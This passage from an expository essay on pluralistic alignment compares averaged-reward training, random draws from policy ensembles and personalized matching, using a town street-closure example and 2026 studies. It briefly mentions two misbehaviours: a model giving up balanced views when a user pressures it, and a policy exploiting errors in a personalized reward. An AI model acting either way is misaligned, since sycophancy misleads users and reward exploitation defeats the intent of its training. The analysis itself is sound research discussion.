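If both groups score C at 2.5, a strongly optimized policy trained on the average reward gives each group about 2.5, as calculated earlier. Choosing at random between the groups' own policies fully preserves their disagreement but gives each group an expected score of only 2. With weak optimization (β = 1), the gap is smaller, with 2.23 for the single policy and 2.09 for the random draw.

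A company can match users to separate policies, but the benefit depends on how often it matches users correctly. The table gives each group's expected reward under strong optimization.

| What the company does | Both groups score C at 1 | Both groups score C at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one policy on the averaged reward | 2 | 2.5 |
| Draws one of two policies at random | 2 | 2 |
| Matches users correctly 60% of the time | 2.4 | 2.4 |
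| Matches users correctly 76% of the time | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lets users choose correctly for themselves | 4 | 4 |

Matching beats a compromise worth 2.5 only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time. In the town, a single comparison of A with B identifies a resident's group with 98% accuracy, but real preferences are harder to infer. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that a particular person would prefer, and the best one was less than 76% accurate in every domain. Picking between two answers is a different task from picking a policy, so this result is only a rough guide, but it suggests that matching can be worthwhile when groups' preferences differ widely, and not when a compromise is nearly as good as each group's favorite.

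The company can't tell from pairwise votes which situation it is in. Each resident ranks C in the middle whether it scores 1 or 2.5, so if people vote consistently, the same ensemble is calibrated to both towns. Before choosing a random draw, the company would need to know how strongly people prefer their favorites to the compromise.

One argument for the draw is that the rewards measure only how much each person likes their own reply. They leave out any benefit to the town from hearing different arguments, or to readers from a model giving novelists different plots. Halpern and colleagues think drawing from several policies is especially useful for creative work. In such work, two users seldom need the same answer, and variety across users may be worth more than a small loss in each reply. But someone who asks once for advice gets either 4 or 0 from the draw, and many people would prefer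 a guaranteed 2.5 even if the averages were equal.

### Inconsistent answers

A resident who asks about the street twice has a 50% chance of getting opposite advice. This could make the model look unreliable, and it would be especially confusing in a long conversation if each message triggered a new draw.

The company could randomly assign each user a policy once and keep it. Each resident would then get consistent advice, and the town would still see both sides equally often. But half the residents would always get the side they dislike, so a random assignment makes little sense without a setting to change it.

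Dierking and colleagues suggest controlling how often each view appears across many prompts instead of across repetitions of one prompt. Their method adds a second penalty to ordinary reward training, with strength λ, for departing from a target mix of views. They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability of each view s becomes proportional to

q(s) · e^(M(s)/λ),

where q(s) is its target share and M(s) is the highest reward of any answer that expresses it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a target of half A and half B, and λ = 1, the policy would give A 69% of the time and B 31%, however small β became. Under ordinary training, B would vanish.

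That calculation is for a single prompt. For training, the researchers group all the prompts about the same value and compare the overall mix of views with the target. In two preliminary tests, this moved the views expressed on one value closer to the target, while the model learned to favor one side of another value. Grouping would let the model answer each question consistently, but it would also let the model meet a 50/50 target by always supporting the street closure and always opposing a library expansion. Residents who disagree about the street would still hear only one side of that question.

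### Echo chambers

Letting people choose a policy gives them what they want, but Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey of social choice and alignment that personalization can narrow what users read and reinforce their existing views. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for personalized reward models, adds that a reward learned only from one user's past feedback may exaggerate that person's preferences. Such a reward is also learned from less data, so a policy can exploit its mistakes more easily.

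Halpern and colleagues present a small ensemble as a compromise, since nobody gets a model tailored to their biases. This limits how extreme a policy can become, but doesn't by itself expose people to other views. If the town has two policies and everyone picks the one that agrees with them, each resident hears only one side. A larger ensemble might at least include a policy for people who are undecided.

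Showing several replies together addresses this more directly. The company could also let the user choose which argument comes first while always including a short account of the other. These measures work only if the model keeps to them when the user objects. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) recommends that tests of pluralism include a second turn in which the user pressures the model, because a model may cover many views at first and then agree with the user.

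Some narrowing is also harmless. A user who always wants shorter summaries doesn't need to see long ones regularly. The concern is stronger for politics, health and other subjects where people's choices affect others or depend on facts they may have wrong.

### Harmful preferences

If 1% of labelers like instructions for harassing a neighbor, a system that picks a policy at random in proportion to labelers' preferences could give such instructions in about 1% of replies to people who ask for them. Under strong optimization, a policy trained on the average reward would almost never give them, so losing a minority preference is an advantage here.

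Halpern and colleagues prove that a calibrated ensemble doesn't need extreme outliers. They measure how often each reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair of answers. For any b of at least 2, a reward function is an outlier if its disagreement rate is more than b times the lowest possible rate, plus (b + 1)√ε. Together, the outliers have at most 1/(b − 1) of the weight, and the company can remove them while keeping the error below (√ε + 1/(b − 1))².

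The guarantee is weak for a divided population. On MultiPref, even the best possible reward function would disagree with a random judge at least 37% of the time. One that always matched the minority's preference would disagree 63% of the time, which is less than twice as often, so it wouldn't count as an outlier. Removal can also increase the error substantially. With b = 5, the bound allows an initial error of 0.01 to rise to about 0.12, a typical miss of 35 percentage points.

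Counting disagreements can't show whether a preference is harmful or just rare. Removing outliers might silence a small religious group and leave a popular prejudice in place. It is better to apply the same safety rule to every policy, based on what the answer says instead of how many people like it. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personalized rewards with a shared safety model that filters or limits unsafe outputs. Someone still has to write the safety rule, and people will disagree about what it should restrict, but they can then argue about particular harms.

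### Questions that need one answer

Some tasks require the same answer for everyone. If a fifth of labelers prefer a confident but wrong answer about the dose of a drug, a calibrated ensemble will reproduce their mistake in about a fifth of replies. If a school uses a model to grade essays, two students who hand in equally good work should get the same grade, whichever policy the system draws. If the town council asks for a draft of the rule on closing the street, it needs one text, because the same rule must apply to every resident.

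Separate policies can still help the council by setting out the case for each side before it decides. But the council must then decide by a vote, a compromise or another rule for combining preferences, so training several policies only postpones the choice of rule. Halpern and colleagues also accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly sensitive issues, though they warn that an apparently neutral answer can be biased in how it frames the question.

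A company could use several policies only for prompts on which people may reasonably differ. *Demographic Pluralism* reports that in 57% of the question-country pairs in one large survey dataset, no answer had more than 60% support. Survey designers choose questions because opinions differ on them, so such disagreement is probably much less common among ordinary chatbot requests.

Sorting the prompts is difficult. Dierking and colleagues use a language model to decide which prompts involve a given value. If it misclassified a prompt, users would get either a single view on a contested question or several answers to a factual one. Many prompts also mix values and facts. Whether the town should close its main street depends partly on what residents value and partly on what would happen to the shops, and only the part about values gives a reason to keep more than one answer.
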